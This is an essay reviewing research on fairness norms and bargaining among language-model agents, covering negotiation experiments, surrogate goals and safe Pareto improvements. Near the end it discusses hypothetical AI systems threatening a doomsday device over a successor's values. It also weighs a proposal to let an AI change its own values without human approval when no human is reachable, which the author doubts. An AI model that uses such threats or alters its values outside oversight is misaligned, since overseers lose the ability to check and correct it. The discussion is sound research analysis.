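*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) paired the language models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 720 games of four rounds each. (Stronger models have since come out.) Two agents bought materials from a shared stock for private projects, such as one that turned three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each could send up to five messages before buying. If together they tried to buy more than the stock held, both got nothing for that round. Under strong conflict, the most they could earn together was half the sum of what each could have earned with the stock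 to itself.

| Pair | Share of the largest total, strong conflict | Failed rounds, strong conflict | Share of the largest total, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68% | 23% | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 64% | 30% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 57% | 39% | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 80% | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74% | 17% | 87% |
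| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 29% | 85% |

Messages helped a great deal. Without them, models playing against themselves got only 18% of the largest total under strong conflict. Surprisingly, when conflict was strong, mixed pairs did at least as well as either model did with itself. The best mixed pair did better because fewer of its rounds failed. In the rounds that didn't fail, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini got about 90% of the largest total whether they played each other or themselves.

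This looks like the reverse of the 2021 result, but the games differ. Yao and colleagues built theirs so that both agents could earn the same amount alone and the largest total could favor either of them. Agents could then take turns, which the uneven concert game rules out as a neutral answer. Yao and colleagues also didn't give the models different welfare functions. The study therefore shows that different models can work together, but it doesn't test whether they could settle a real disagreement about fairness.

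The models tended to split things equally when another division would have earned the pair more. Each could find the best division when working alone with full information, so inability to do the arithmetic doesn't explain this. Yao and colleagues call it "perfunctory fairness", which seems apt, since an equal split is an easy way to end a negotiation. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports a related weakness in language models that act as buyers and sellers. They reach agreements easily but have trouble finding ones that are both efficient and evenly split.

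### Equality and the total when a model decides alone

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to find the fairest way to divide objects among other people, with no negotiation. They compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro with people who had answered the same ten problems for Herreiner and Puppe. All four models are now out of date, so the percentages matter less than the factors that changed them.

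The models rarely proposed the most equal division. On one problem, 33% of people chose the division that gave everyone the same value, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna conclude that the models tolerate inequality and put efficiency first.

But equality was unusually wasteful in these problems. Hosseini and Khanna give the example of one person who values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and another who values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each can get exactly 35 if they throw one object away, but handing out all three can give them 45 and 65. In nine of the ten problems, the most equal division was inefficient in this way. A model that rejects the most equal division may only be avoiding waste, as people do when they bargain for real money.

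The tenth problem is a better test because it included some money, which could make everyone equally well off without wasting anything. People found that solution 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8% and Gemini 2%, while the other two models never did. Even here, the models may have reached unequal divisions through a shortcut rather than by choosing inequality. They tended to hand out objects one at a time to whoever valued each most, which seldom leads to equal values.

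The models' answers changed when they could pick from a menu of divisions. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time on each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time overall. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever chose it, and Gemini most often chose the largest total. Much of the apparent indifference to equality in GPT-4o and Claude was therefore a failure to find equal divisions.

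Instructions had a limited effect. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o to care about minimizing inequality, its answers did so about 17% of the time, and the other models did worse. The order in which a problem listed the objects or people also affected the models' answers. When a model was one of the recipients, it sometimes favored itself and sometimes sacrificed its own share, whereas people's answers didn't change significantly when they became recipients.

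### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, put each model in the position of a bargainer by telling it that it was one of four pirates dividing ten objects. Some questions asked whether its share was acceptable, and others whether it wanted to keep its share or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping the share as judging it fair. 150 people had already answered the same questions in the same order. The table gives the percentage of shares judged fair by people and by four of the models.

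| | Asked whether the share is acceptable | Asked whether to swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |

GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, was far harder to satisfy than people when asked about acceptability. Changing the question also affected its answers less than it affected people's, and it shifted DeepSeek-R1's answers in the opposite direction from everyone else's. The more advanced models nearly always accepted a share if nobody else's looked better to them, and hardly ever accepted one that met only a weaker standard.

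The swaps are closer to the choice between equality and the total. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But most models never accepted a loss to help the other pirate, and a substantial number of people did. Someone who wanted the largest total would accept a loss whenever it was smaller than the other pirate's gain. These models therefore don't behave much like maximizers of the total when they have a stake of their own. They look more like self-interested bargainers who usually accept a swap that leaves no one worse off.

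Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models could see only their own share and were asked about it, their reasoning mostly concerned whether it was worth a quarter of the treasure. When they were asked about swapping, their reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, unless no one else had a better share. A designer can therefore choose a norm unintentionally through the wording of a question.

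### Whom the agent should serve

An agent can seek as much as possible for its user, or it can give some weight to both parties. The case for serving the user is that the other side usually has an agent too. A woman who sends an assistant to negotiate would be dismayed if it accepted (40,120) on her behalf because a stranger gained more than she lost. Once other agents detected that hers favored a larger total, they would exaggerate how much their own users stood to gain.

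But two agents that care only about their users may both hold out for the 120. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites an experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which training a negotiating model to maximize its own reward destroyed the balance between the two sides. The paper concludes that designers can't rely on training alone and should enforce fairness while the agent is running. That may be good advice, but the paper also cites a study in which better-designed training brought back nearly even outcomes. Enforcement also leaves the original problem of choosing which rule to enforce.

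A more self-interested argument for weighing both sides is that a company whose assistant works for both buyers and sellers could favor the largest total out of concern for its own users alone. That policy works badly for a user who is always the poorer party, and she would be right to ask for a different assistant.

### One norm or several

A single fixed norm makes an agent predictable and hard to exploit. If every company gave its agents the same fixed norm, strangers would do almost as well as partners, as the tit-for-tat agents did. Stastny and colleagues suggest in their draft that companies could agree on a welfare function in advance, but they doubt that companies could coordinate fully once their systems became complicated.

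A universal norm has drawbacks even if everyone adopts it. People disagree about fairness, and Han and colleagues point out that one strict rule can't represent all their views. If many systems share the rule, they may all refuse the same divisions, including ones their users would gladly have accepted. The researchers also trained two models on people's answers, but the improvement was uneven, and one model mostly learned to copy the most common answer.

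An agent that lists several acceptable norms can reach more agreements, but this rewards partners who list only one. When nearly everyone is flexible, only a shared standard or the agent's reputation would stop a selfish designer from having his agent insist on his favorite norm. A list is also safer if it leaves out norms that no impartial person would defend.

### Whether to announce the norm

The main argument for disclosure is that agents can't find an overlap between their lists if they keep them secret. Disclosure can also help an agent with only one norm. The economist Thomas Schelling described a buyer's agent whose directors have authorized at most $16,000 for a house. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already committed himself to $19,000, in which case the two sides only learn sooner that there will be no deal.

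An agent that accepts both norms has more to lose than an agent that accepts only one. If it announces that it accepts both, it gives its partner a reason to insist on one of them. If it pretends to accept only one, it may fail to reach an agreement with a partner who would have been happy with the other.

How much a negotiator loses by disclosing its preferences depends on the other side's skill. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model negotiators their opponents' preferences. The models interpreted this information early and accurately but didn't reliably get better deals from it. Opening offers influenced the result much more. Disclosure may therefore do fairly little harm for now, but a designer shouldn't count on opponents continuing to use the information this poorly.

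Han and colleagues recommend that a model tell its user the criterion behind its recommendation. This reveals nothing to the other side if the report stays private, and it lets the user overrule a standard she doesn't share. I see little case against it beyond the risk that the model misreports how it decided.

### A cheaper way to disagree

Agents who can't agree on a norm may still be able to reduce the harm if bargaining fails. The siblings, for example, will get only 30 each from a forced auction if they can't agree about the house. Before bargaining, they could agree that failure will lead to an ordinary sale instead, worth 50 each. If they then bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, neither can end up worse off, whatever each thinks is fair. Such an arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, whatever their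 original strategies were.

The hard part is bargaining exactly as before. A sister who would have accepted 40 to avoid the auction now gets 50 by refusing, so she has a strong reason to refuse. She would have to keep making concessions as if refusing still led to the auction. That is hard for a person, but a designer could build a program to do it.

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case risks from AI, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. In one of its examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The proposed improvement changes their programs so that they make the same demands but, if they fail to agree, fight for control without the device. DiGiovanni also suggests that they could simulate a war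 and honor the result. The advantage is that neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair share or lower its own demand.

A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob could have his agent care as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the threat fails and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

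Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of getting a language model to treat the two kinds of threat alike, using 101 scenarios. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked much less well than the best alternatives. One of these was to retrain the model (the researchers used GPT-3.5, which is now very old). Another split the task into three steps:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
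2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten version.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, and Alice would then go back to threatening the business. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, since the model handled everything else as usual. Bob must still convince Alice that his agent works this way, which may be harder than building the agent.

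The case against safe Pareto improvements is mostly about incentives. DiGiovanni lists three dangers:

- A party may demand more because failure has become cheaper.
- A party who refuses to join may bargain harder against those who do.
- The parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt, which puts them back where they started.

One response to the first danger is to join only if the other side demands the same as it would have without your participation. This does not fully remove the danger, because an agent that demands 60% whether or not you join might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that you wouldn't.

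*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, addresses all three dangers for programs that can read each other's code. Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each party prefers to join and does at least as well as if it had given in completely. In the concert game, this would guarantee (2,1). The paper also proves that no better guarantee is possible in general. The assumptions are demanding because each party must be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances.

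*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies parties who play a substitute game whose results determine what happens in the real one. Letting the parties pay each other made safe Pareto improvements more common and larger in randomly generated games, though many bargainers, like the two siblings, can't make such payments.

DiGiovanni's most urgent worry is that early decisions will rule out these arrangements. Two systems might each commit to demanding 60% before either can see the other's decision. A developer might also forbid a system to change its own values without human approval, which sounds prudent but would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if no human could be reached. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case and thinks it would add very little risk. I am less sure, because the exception would let a system change its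 values when nobody could check what it was doing, and DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements. It would be safer for developers to choose any surrogate goal themselves before the system starts bargaining.
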